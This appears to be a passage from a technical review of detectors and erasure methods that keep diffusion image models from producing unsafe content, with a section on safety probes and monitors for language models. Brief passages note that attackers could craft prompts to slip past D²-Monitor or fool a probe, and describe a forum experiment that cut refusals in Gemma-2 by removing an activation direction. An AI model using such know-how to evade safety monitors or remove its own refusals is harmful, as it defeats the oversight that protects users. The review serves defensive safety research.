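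Detect-and-Guide also describes a type of failure that depends on timing. Some prompts trigger memorised pictures, which take shape within the first few steps. The method starts steering only after five steps, when such a picture is hard to change. Detecting the content at that point would still be useful, because the operator could stop the run. According to the paper, a map from a single step can be enough for detection.

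For each other concept, Li and colleagues used three labelled pictures. They learned embeddings for blood and weapons and combined them with the nudity embedding by taking the highest map value at each position. They also removed the cartoon dog Snoopy. The evidence is a few example pictures, which show that the procedure can work for other concepts but not how reliably.

### Splitting a harm into families

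*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam et al., 2026) divides each harm into families rather than representing it with a single embedding. A single embedding for "violence" would have to represent blood, weapons and fistfights, which look very different. Sexual content, for example, has four families: naked bodies, sexual acts, exposed body parts and suggestive poses.

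For each family, an "exemplar pack" contains short keywords, example pictures and safe alternatives. For example, "clothed body" replaces "naked body", and "warm hug" replaces a sexual act. A language model drafted the packs from the concept's name and a few examples, and the researchers edited them lightly. The method requires no training.

The first of its two detectors decides when to intervene. At each step it computes

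cos(d_prompt, d_harm)

where d_prompt is the difference between the network's noise prediction with the user's prompt and with an empty one, and d_harm is the same difference for a few general terms, such as "nudity" and "naked body", averaged into one embedding. In a toy example with two numbers, let d_prompt be (2, 1) and d_harm be (1, 2). The cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. The method switches on when the cosine exceeds a threshold, set between 0.35 and 0.6 depending on the harm and the image model, and stays on for the rest of the run.

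This detector uses predicted noise instead of attention. Like a linear probe, it computes a weighted sum, here over d_prompt with d_harm as the weights, but the network recalculates these weights at every step. Detection alone would require one extra run of the network per step for each harm. The full method needs about 11 runs per step and takes 14.0 seconds per picture, compared with 2.6 seconds for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4.

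The second detector decides where to intervene. Its two parts, which Kil and colleagues call "probes", supply keys to the model's cross-attention, and the image supplies the queries. Neither is a trained classifier. One part enters a family's keywords and records which image positions attend to them. The other replaces a few token vectors of an empty prompt with the average CLIP vectors of each family's example pictures. At each position, the method takes the higher of the two values for each family and assigns the position to the family with the highest result.

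Before that comparison, it sharpens each rescaled attention value a into a weight:

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − β)))

With β = 0.1, the text setting for nudity, a position with no attention still gets a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.05 at β = 0.3. The guidance for nudity therefore acts on the whole picture with at least about a quarter of its full strength, and the mask only makes it stronger in some regions. Kil and colleagues show heatmaps in which the right regions stand out, but leave measuring them against correct masks to future work.

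### Grouped or pooled, many pictures or few

Each version of the method was tested on 60 prompts for each of I2P's seven harms, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL classified each picture as safe, a partial violation, a full violation or not relevant to the concept. The safety rate combines safe pictures and partial violations. All figures are percentages averaged over the seven harms.

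| Version | Safety rate | Full violations | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 73.6 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| One pooled group per harm | 67.6 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Text queries only | 65.0 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| Image queries only | 65.7 | 18.3 | 16.0 |
| Always on | 63.8 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| No safeguard | 35.0 | 63.1 | 1.9 |

Grouping the examples into families raises the safety rate by 6 points over averaging them all into one group. The gain is largest for self-harm (11.6 points) and illegal activity (10.0), while the rate for sexual content stays at 98.3%. Full violations are almost equally common in both versions, and the gain comes mainly from fewer pictures drifting off topic. Families therefore seem to help the method replace unsafe content more than find it. In both versions, the first detector uses a single average per harm, which the researchers argue suits a general alarm better.

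Very few example pictures are necessary. For sexual content, the safety rate is 98.3% with anywhere from no pictures to 16, because the keywords are enough. For hate, it rises from 55.0% with no pictures to 61.7% with one or two and 65.0% with eight or more. Having some pictures probably matters more than adding others, since the increase from 61.7% to 65.0% is only from 37 successes to 39 on 60 prompts and could easily be chance.

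Simple keywords also work fairly well. The average safety rate is 71.0% when each family's name is its only target keyword, and 69.8% when a language model writes one pair of keywords per family and nobody edits them. But Kil and colleagues chose the thresholds and guidance strength separately for each harm on small held-out sets, and the rate drops to 66.0% with one shared setting. For a new concept, an operator would need some test prompts for this tuning even if the pack took minutes to write.

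These ablations provide only indirect evidence about the detectors. As with Detect-and-Guide, the first detector seems to raise false alarms on harmless prompts. The CLIP score on COCO captions falls from 0.265 to 0.255, which couldn't happen if the detector never triggered on them.

### Prompts that never name the harm

Example pictures should be most useful when a prompt avoids risky words. The researchers give "a dark exchange in an alley" as an example of a prompt for a drug deal. They tested 100 such metaphorical prompts for each of four harms on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. The table shows the safety rate in percent.

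| Harm | SD 3, no safeguard | SD 3, exemplar packs | FLUX, no safeguard | FLUX, exemplar packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 50 | 84 | 62 | 97 |
| Violent | 0 | 23 | 2 | 67 |
| Illegal | 19 | 50 | 32 | 58 |
| Disturbing | 35 | 47 | 51 | 96 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, exemplar packs averaged 51.0%, compared with 37.8% for the best competing method. On FLUX, the researchers compared their method only with the unprotected model. Results on violent and disturbing prompts differed greatly between the two models, perhaps because the detectors missed more cases on Stable Diffusion 3 or because the steering was too weak there. The share of runs that triggered the first detector would help distinguish these explanations.

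It is also unclear how much the example pictures (the image queries) contribute here, because the test without them used I2P prompts. In that test, removing them lowered the safety rate from 58.3% to 35.0% for self-harm and from 66.7% to 55.0% for hate. For harassment, the rate rose slightly, from 63.3% to 65.0%, even though the researchers credit the image queries with the method's large lead over a competitor on that harm.

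The first detector doesn't use the example pictures. If a metaphorical prompt doesn't push the predicted noise in the same direction as the general terms for the harm, the image queries don't run. The packs can therefore help with such a prompt only if the network already associates the metaphor with the harm.

### Stored patches as unsafe anchors

*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* also uses example pictures, but it compares attention outputs with other attention outputs. It generates a few unsafe pictures with FLUX, marks the unsafe regions with Grounded-SAM, and stores the attention outputs of the patches in those regions at the last denoising step as "unsafe anchors". Two pictures give 29 anchors.

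In a new run, the method reads the attention output O of each patch at the same block, the tenth single-stream block. It averages the patch's similarity to the n anchors o₁ to oₙ:

score = (1/n) Σ (O · oᵢ) / √D = O · ō / √D

where D is the length of the vectors and ō is the average anchor. A patch counts as unsafe if its score reaches a threshold τ. By this formula, the detector is a linear probe on attention outputs, with weights ō/√D and bias −τ. The researchers stop at two pictures partly because more anchors take more computing, but an operator could average the anchors once and store a single vector.

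Unlike logistic regression, this probe gets its weights from unsafe patches only. If all patches in a block have something in common, ō will contain it, and harmless patches will get fairly high scores. The threshold, which ranges from 0.3 for weapons to 0.6 for nudity, has to compensate for this. Subtracting the average of some safe patches from ō might reduce the problem. Setting the threshold for a new concept involves generating test pictures at a series of values to find one that removes a lot of harm without lowering the CLIP score much.

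Taking anchors from more than one annotated picture hardly helps. On 1,039 adversarial prompts, the share of generated pictures that were nude was 43.2% without a safeguard, 9.4% with anchors from one annotated picture, 9.3% with two and 8.9% with eight. The difference between one and eight is about five generated pictures.

The paper also measured detection itself. It compared the anchors with ordinary attention to the concept's name, using COCO captions to measure false positives:

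| Concept | Anchors, accuracy | Anchors, false positives | Word attention, accuracy | Word attention, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 98% | 6% | 93% | 5% |
| Pikachu | 99% | 4% | 97% | 1% |
| Weapons | 88% | 18% | 88% | 18% |
| Blood | 99% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The paper calls the first measure "localization accuracy" without specifying whether it counts patches or whole pictures. If it counts patches, high accuracy is easier to reach because most patches are usually harmless. The false-positive rates are clearer. Even on tame captions, they are 6% for nudity and 18% for weapons. When few requests are unsafe, those rates are too high for a filter that refuses requests.

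Word attention does nearly as well in this test, presumably because the prompts name the concept. Anchors should have a clearer advantage with disguised prompts, or when a user uploads an unsafe picture and asks for a harmless edit.

Detection was 99% accurate for blood, but suppression reduced the share of pictures with blood only from 68% to 33.3%.

The anchors come from finished pictures, yet they already work at the first step, when the latent is almost pure noise. With anchors built from pictures of Taylor Swift, the highest patch score at that step was 0.58 for her pictures and 0.19 for COCO pictures. For Van Gogh's style, the scores were 0.49 and 0.22. The paper doesn't give first-step scores for nudity or violence.

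This early signal may come mostly from the prompt. Averaged over ten prompts, attention from image patches to text dominated FLUX's single-stream blocks only during the first three of 28 steps. After that, the patches attended mainly to each other. As with Attention Head Vectors, a high score at step 1 could therefore just mean that the prompt names Taylor Swift.

The anchors also transferred to another model without changes. Vectors from FLUX.1-dev reduced the share of nude pictures generated by FLUX.1-schnell from 42.9% to 14.7%. The result on FLUX.1-dev itself was somewhat better, at 9.3%. This shows that a stored concept representation can transfer between models, though the two are so closely related that this was an easy case.

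### When a ruined picture counts as safe

Most published safety rates come from binary classifiers such as NudeNet. Strong suppression can reduce a picture to noise, and Kil and colleagues report that binary classifiers often pass such pictures as safe. NudeNet does so because it finds no body parts in the noise. It also wrongly flags ordinary swimwear.

This is why the researchers added the "not relevant" category. On Ring-A-Bell, an erasure method called RECE produced no full violations, but 45.6% of its pictures didn't show a person, compared with 3.8% for the unprotected model. The strongest setting of SLD reduced full violations on self-harm prompts from 55.0% to 8.3%, but raised the share of irrelevant pictures from 1.7% to 86.7%.

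The "not relevant" category also includes coherent pictures of something else, so it gives only an upper limit on how many pictures collapsed. In a separate robustness test of their own method, the researchers inspected every "not relevant" picture by hand and found them all coherent.

The results of Li and colleagues support the same conclusion. NudeNet detected nothing unsafe in the images that SalUn, another erasure method, produced from sexual I2P prompts, but SalUn's text-matching score on harmless captions was only 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the unprotected model. Some of SalUn's apparent success on unsafe prompts may therefore come from damaged or unrelated pictures.

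The new safety rate has its own weakness, because it counts partial violations as successes. With exemplar packs, the safety rate for self-harm is 58.3%, but only 10.0% of pictures are fully safe, compared with 11.7% without a safeguard. The rate also depends on Qwen3-VL, whose labels matched human ratings 82.6% of the time overall, ranging from 70.0% for harassment to 93.0% for sexual content.

Erase rates from different papers can also measure different things. Detect-and-Guide's 92% on I2P is the reduction in NudeNet detections relative to the unprotected model. The 91% for unsafe anchors appears to be the percentage of all pictures that contain no nudity, which is already 57% for unprotected FLUX. The reduction relative to unprotected FLUX is 78%.

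Collapsed pictures matter for a probe's training labels mainly if the training runs had a safeguard switched on, because unmodified models rarely produce noise. If some runs collapse under strong guidance and a binary classifier labels them safe, the probe could learn to treat signs of damage as signs of safety. Similarly, if a probe correctly detects nudity at step 5 of a test run and a safeguard then ruins the picture, the detection will count as a false alarm under the final label. Recording training and test runs with all safeguards off would avoid both errors, and a "ruined" label would let researchers exclude any remaining failures.

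## What probes on language models show about generalisation

Researchers who build detectors for image models rarely train a probe on one source of data and test it unchanged on another. This test is more common for language models. Probes usually lose a good deal of accuracy on the new source, though some of the reasons may be specific to text.

### Counting hesitant steps

Among language models, diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream are the most similar to image generators. They start with the prompt followed by masked positions. At each denoising step, the network predicts all the missing tokens at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. Masks take the place of noise, and every position can attend to every other, as in FLUX.

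Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, built a safety monitor for these models that starts with a linear probe. (They are a different team from the one behind Wukong.) The monitor works like this:

1. At each denoising step, average one layer's output over all text positions.
2. Apply a linear probe to this average. A score above zero means "unsafe".
3. Call the step hesitant if its score is within a distance τ of zero, and count the hesitant steps.
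4. If the count is no higher than a limit λ, let the majority of steps decide.
5. Otherwise, pass everything from the first hesitant step to the last to a larger, nonlinear probe, which decides alone.

Suppose the scores over eight steps are 2.1, 1.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.6, −0.1, 1.2 and 1.8, with τ = 0.5 and λ = 2. Steps 3, 4 and 6 are hesitant, so the count is 3, and the larger probe receives steps 3 to 6. Without this second check, a majority vote would have classified the text as unsafe, six to two.

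The larger probe trains only on examples with at least one hesitant step. To find them, the researchers split the training data into parts and score each part with a probe fitted on the others. A probe is usually overconfident on examples it was fitted on, so using the same probe to score them would hide much of the hesitation.

The linear probe's F1 is about 30 points lower on the most hesitant cases than on those without hesitation, which is unsurprising because a probe can be expected to make most of its mistakes near its threshold. The hesitation count works better than measures of how uncertain the language model is about its next words. Liu and colleagues don't compare it with the distance between the average score and the threshold, which would be a tougher comparison and requires no counting.

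On WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the version with a small neural network as its second probe passes on about a quarter of cases. With LLaDA-8B-Instruct, it raises the average F1 across the safe and unsafe classes from 87.6% to 89.5%. About 81% of the cases passed on are adversarial prompts, compared with 47% of the whole collection.

The gain is much larger on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, where F1 rises from 77.2 to 90.3. But part of this gain may come from the linear probe's threshold being set too low. The published precision and recall imply that only about 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would be about 93% accurate, compared with 90.9% for the linear probe.

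An image service could use the same scheme, perhaps with a decoded thumbnail as the second check. To save generation time, it would have to count hesitant steps only early in sampling, because D²-Monitor uses the whole run and so saves none. The D²-Monitor paper also warns that an attacker could design prompts that keep hesitation low and so avoid the larger probe.

### The same monitor on other prompts

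For the transfer test, Liu and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat and on a set of prompts from OpenAI. The table shows F1 for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard, a separate language model that reads the prompt, was fine-tuned on the same training data.

| Detector | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | OpenAI's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all steps | 87.6 | 67.8 | 63.9 |
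| D²-Monitor, attention version | 89.3 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard | 89.9 | 80.4 | 74.5 |

The drop is partly due to the shift and partly because ToxicChat is harder for the linear probe. The linear probe scores 77.2 on ToxicChat when trained on it, and about 9 points lower when trained on different data. D²-Monitor, which is more flexible, scores 90.1 when trained on ToxicChat and about 15 points lower after the shift, but it still outperforms the linear probe.

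Its lead over other probes after the shift is less certain. The researchers chose τ and λ using labelled examples from the new collection. On ToxicChat, F1 varies by 3.3 points across the settings they tried, and the lead over the next-best probe is 3.1 points. An operator without labelled examples from the new source might therefore see no advantage.

Llama Guard's better transfer may not carry over to images, because the labels in these collections describe the prompt, which is what Llama Guard reads. If the labels described finished pictures, as Wukong's do, a text filter would lose this advantage.

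Most of the linear probe's signal in language models doesn't seem to depend on the model learning to refuse harmful requests. On WildGuardMix, the probe scores 85.3 on LLaDA-8B-Base, which has no instruction training, and 87.6 on the Instruct version. This is encouraging for image models. Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests, which may make harmfulness easier to probe by leading the models to represent it, but Stable Diffusion has no such training.

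### Is it the prompt or the run?

D²-Monitor predicts a property of the prompt, which stays in the network's input at every step. *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (Chiu and Liu, 2026) instead predicts whether the finished answer will be correct. This is closer to predicting whether a picture will be unsafe, although correctness and safety are very different properties.

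They ran LLaDA and Dream for 128 steps on four kinds of task and recorded every layer's activations at seven steps, including the first and last. They divided the answer into four regions, averaged the activations within each region, reduced each average to 64 numbers and fitted a logistic regression for each combination of step, layer and region. They also trained a probe on Qwen-2.5, an ordinary language model, to predict the diffusion models' success from the prompt alone. All values in the table are AUROC.

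| Task | Qwen, prompt only | LLaDA, first step | LLaDA, best step | Dream, first step | Dream, best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| School mathematics | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Programming | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Science questions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

At the first step, the probes do little or no better than the probe on Qwen, which has no access to the run, so they seem to detect mainly that some tasks are difficult for any model. The later improvement of 0.04 to 0.11 is better evidence that the probes use information from the run itself, though it could also come from further processing of the prompt.

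A second test supports this reading. On the JSON tasks, Chiu and Liu started five runs per task with different random seeds, scored them with the probe at the second step and finished only the most promising one. This didn't raise the share of correct answers. The probe's scores separated easy tasks from hard ones but didn't help in choosing between runs of the same task.

Both tests would be easy to repeat on an image model. Researchers could compare a detector's score at the first step with the score of a probe on the text encoder, or of a probe on a different image model given the same prompt. Equal scores would provide no evidence that the detector had learned anything about the picture. The comparison would be especially useful for Attention Head Vectors, which work best at the first step.

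The best layer also depends on the task. In LLaDA, it is usually between layers 22 and 28 of 33. In Dream, it is mostly between layers 15 and 25 of 29, but on the JSON tasks it moves down to layers 4 to 7 in the later steps. Some of this movement could be noise, since there are only 272 JSON tasks. Still, it is a reason to search again for the best layer when training a probe for a new concept, as the layer-by-layer experiments on image models also suggest.

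### Fitted boundaries and class means

Attention Head Vectors and stored unsafe patches use averages of examples, while most other linear detectors for images fit their weights. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared the two approaches on nine ordinary language models with up to 70 billion parameters, using the activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer. The class-mean method measures whether a new activation is closer to the average safe or the average unsafe one. The fitted method uses a logistic regression for each layer. In both methods, a final logistic regression combines summaries of the scores from all layers.

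To test transfer, the researchers trained on six of the seven safety benchmarks and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each benchmark. Before comparing the methods, they had picked ToxicChat, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF as especially hard.

| Test data | Class means, AUROC | Fitted boundaries, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training benchmarks | 0.883 | 0.950 |
| A benchmark left out of training, average of seven | 0.874 | 0.882 |
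| A hard benchmark left out of training, average of three | 0.837 | 0.825 |

A two-dimensional example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, x and y. The average of x is 1 for unsafe prompts and −1 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The average of y is 0.2 for unsafe prompts and −0.2 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both classes. The class averages are therefore four standard deviations apart in y and two in x.

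The difference between the class means is (2, 0.4), so the class-mean method relies almost entirely on x. With plenty of data, logistic regression settles on weights proportional to each difference divided by the variance:

2 / 1² = 2 for x, and 0.4 / 0.1² = 40 for y.

If the numbers are normally distributed, the class means give an AUROC of 0.93 on the training data and the fitted weights give 0.999. Now suppose y reflects a writing style that unsafe prompts happened to share in training, and that in the new data y averages zero in both classes. The AUROC for the class means falls only to 0.92, but for the fitted weights it falls to 0.74, because they still multiply y by 40 and y is now noise.

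But this works only because the unreliable number has the small spread. If x instead loses its connection to safety and y keeps it, the class means fall to 0.52, while the fitted weights still reach 0.99. Averaging therefore protects against small, precise shortcuts but not against large ones. In an image model, the difference between paintings and photographs could easily be large.

The reversal in the real data is small (0.012 AUROC) and seems to come mostly from one benchmark. In a closely related comparison, Sim and Park projected each layer's activations onto the difference between the class means. This method scored 0.877 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.799 for fitted boundaries. The fitted boundaries did better on BeaverTails (0.767 to 0.733), and the two were nearly equal on PKU-SafeRLHF. Both averaged 0.889 over all seven left-out benchmarks.

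On the hard benchmarks, the gap between safe and unsafe scores was 0.85 standard deviations for fitted boundaries and 0.96 for class means. Fitted boundaries kept 31% of the gap they had in training, and class means kept 95%. The difference between these percentages partly reflects ordinary overfitting, because the training gap was measured on the same prompts that the boundaries were fitted to.

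Using several layers helped more reliably. On left-out benchmarks, the best single-layer probe averaged 0.842, while a combination of fitted probes from all layers averaged 0.889. For an image detector, spreading the probe over several layers may therefore protect better against distribution shift than replacing fitted weights with averages.

### From invented conversations to real ones

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested a larger shift in a 2025 project on detecting "high-stakes" conversations, in which a wrong answer from a language model could cause real harm. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples and fitted probes to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31. They then tested the probes on six collections outside the training data, including medical transcripts, mental health discussions and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

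The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 without any training on the new collections. This is a strong result for such a large change in the text. However, GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the experiment doesn't show how the probes would do under a different labeller's standards. (The labels agreed with human ones 86.7% of the time, more often than the human annotators agreed with each other.)

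At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probes caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases. If an image detector had the same rates and 1% of requests were unsafe, about 70% of its alarms would be false. Llama-3.3-70B itself caught about 55% of high-stakes cases when asked to judge the conversations. The researchers therefore recommend using a probe as a first filter and passing uncertain cases to a language model. Even a small language model that performed worse than the probe improved the results when the two were combined.

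Adding 32 labelled examples from the new source raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. This may be the most useful result for an image service. Labelling 256 of its own pictures would take a person an hour or two, and could correct a probe that had learned some peculiarity of I2P or COCO. But if 1% of traffic were unsafe, 256 randomly chosen pictures would contain only two or three unsafe ones, so the service would need to look for more unsafe ones.

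The way the probes combine positions is less likely to carry over to image generation. Averaging over the whole conversation worked well, and better than using only the highest-scoring position, probably because the stakes depend on the context. A small unsafe detail in an image is usually unsafe whatever surrounds it, so the highest-scoring patch may be more useful for images.

### Detecting, steering and removing

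A good probe doesn't show that the network uses the direction it has found. Let v be a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and h an activation. There are three different things one can do with v:

- Detect: calculate v · h and compare it with a threshold.
- Steer: replace h with h − αv and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer as α grows.
- Remove: replace h with h − (v · h)v, which leaves no component along v, and see whether the behaviour still occurs.

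Suppose an image model draws a nude person whenever the first of two activations is above 1. The second activation tends to be higher in the same runs, but later layers don't use it. A typical unsafe run has h = (3, 1) and a typical safe one has h = (0, −1). A probe with v = (0.6, 0.8) gives them scores of 2.6 and −0.8, so it separates them easily.

Steering with α = 5 changes the unsafe activation to (0, −3), and the nudity disappears. Removing v instead changes it to (1.44, −1.08). The first number is still above 1, so the model still draws a nude person. Steering worked only because a large shift along v also lowered the first number.

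An informal experiment posted on a forum found this pattern for refusals in Google's language model Gemma-2. The difference between the class means could be used to detect and steer refusals, but removing it increased refusals by 3 percentage points. The experimenter then took out the direction along which examples within each class varied most and recalculated the difference between the means. Removing this new direction reduced refusals by 17 percentage points.

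A detector can work well without using a direction the model relies on. But its accuracy then depends on a correlation that may not hold for new prompts, and an attacker may be able to change the detector's output without changing the picture. The probes for depth and apparent gender in Stable Diffusion passed a steering test, but that doesn't rule out these problems.

Removal tests can also be hard to interpret. Removing a direction may have no effect because later layers rebuild the missing information from elsewhere, or it may have an effect only because it damages the network in general. In SafeRoPE's experiments on FLUX, even random rotations removed most of the blood from the images, so a removal test on an image model should include random directions for comparison.

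### Controls for an image probe

Matched examples make it harder for a probe to succeed through style or vocabulary. McKenzie and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on their invented conversations and discarded the examples it was most confident about, such as those that relied on "emergency". The filter didn't remove the problem completely, because the probe still flagged a sentence about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit. The same filter could run on the prompts used to generate images. Pairs of safe and unsafe images from the same prompt would be more closely matched.

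Some differences are easier to correct after generation. Chiu and Liu worried that their probes were detecting the length of an answer, which other probes could predict with an AUROC of up to 0.99. When they selected correct and incorrect answers with the same distribution of lengths and retrained their probes, AUROC fell by at most 0.09. With pictures, one could match brightness, the number of people, or the share of paintings in the same way.

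Leaving a whole concept out of training tests whether the probe has learned to detect unsafe content in general. Suppose nudity raises one activation, blood a second and weapons a third. Training on only nudity and blood would not lead the probe to put any weight on the third activation, so it would miss weapons. It could detect them only if all three concepts also raised some shared activation.

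Sim and Park left out a benchmark, which is a weaker test of generalisation because the other six may cover the same harms. A single general direction may not be enough. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models Activation*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate probe for each domain and language, on the grounds that "safe" and "unsafe" mean different things in each. With 500 examples per domain, F1 exceeded 0.90 for finance and law in the stronger models but was in the mid-0.70s for social media.

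For an image model, one could train a probe on six of I2P's seven harm categories and test it on the seventh. But a high score would be convincing only with matched safe examples, because the probe might otherwise be recognising I2P's style.

Shuffling the labels shows how high a score can get by chance. The researcher assigns the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at random, then repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer. Chiu and Liu got AUROC values of 0.53 to 0.58 this way. The values are above 0.5 because the procedure selects the best of many probes, and some will usually score slightly higher than 0.5 by chance.

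The effect could be larger in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 1,600 combinations of layer and step. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe test pictures, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of 1,600 independent useless probes would reach about 0.64. Neighbouring layers and steps are similar, so the true figure would be lower. Shuffling the labels is a simple way to measure it, but can't reveal a confound, because it breaks the labels' link with writing style as well as with harm. A probe that had learned only style would still score far better on the real labels than on shuffled ones.
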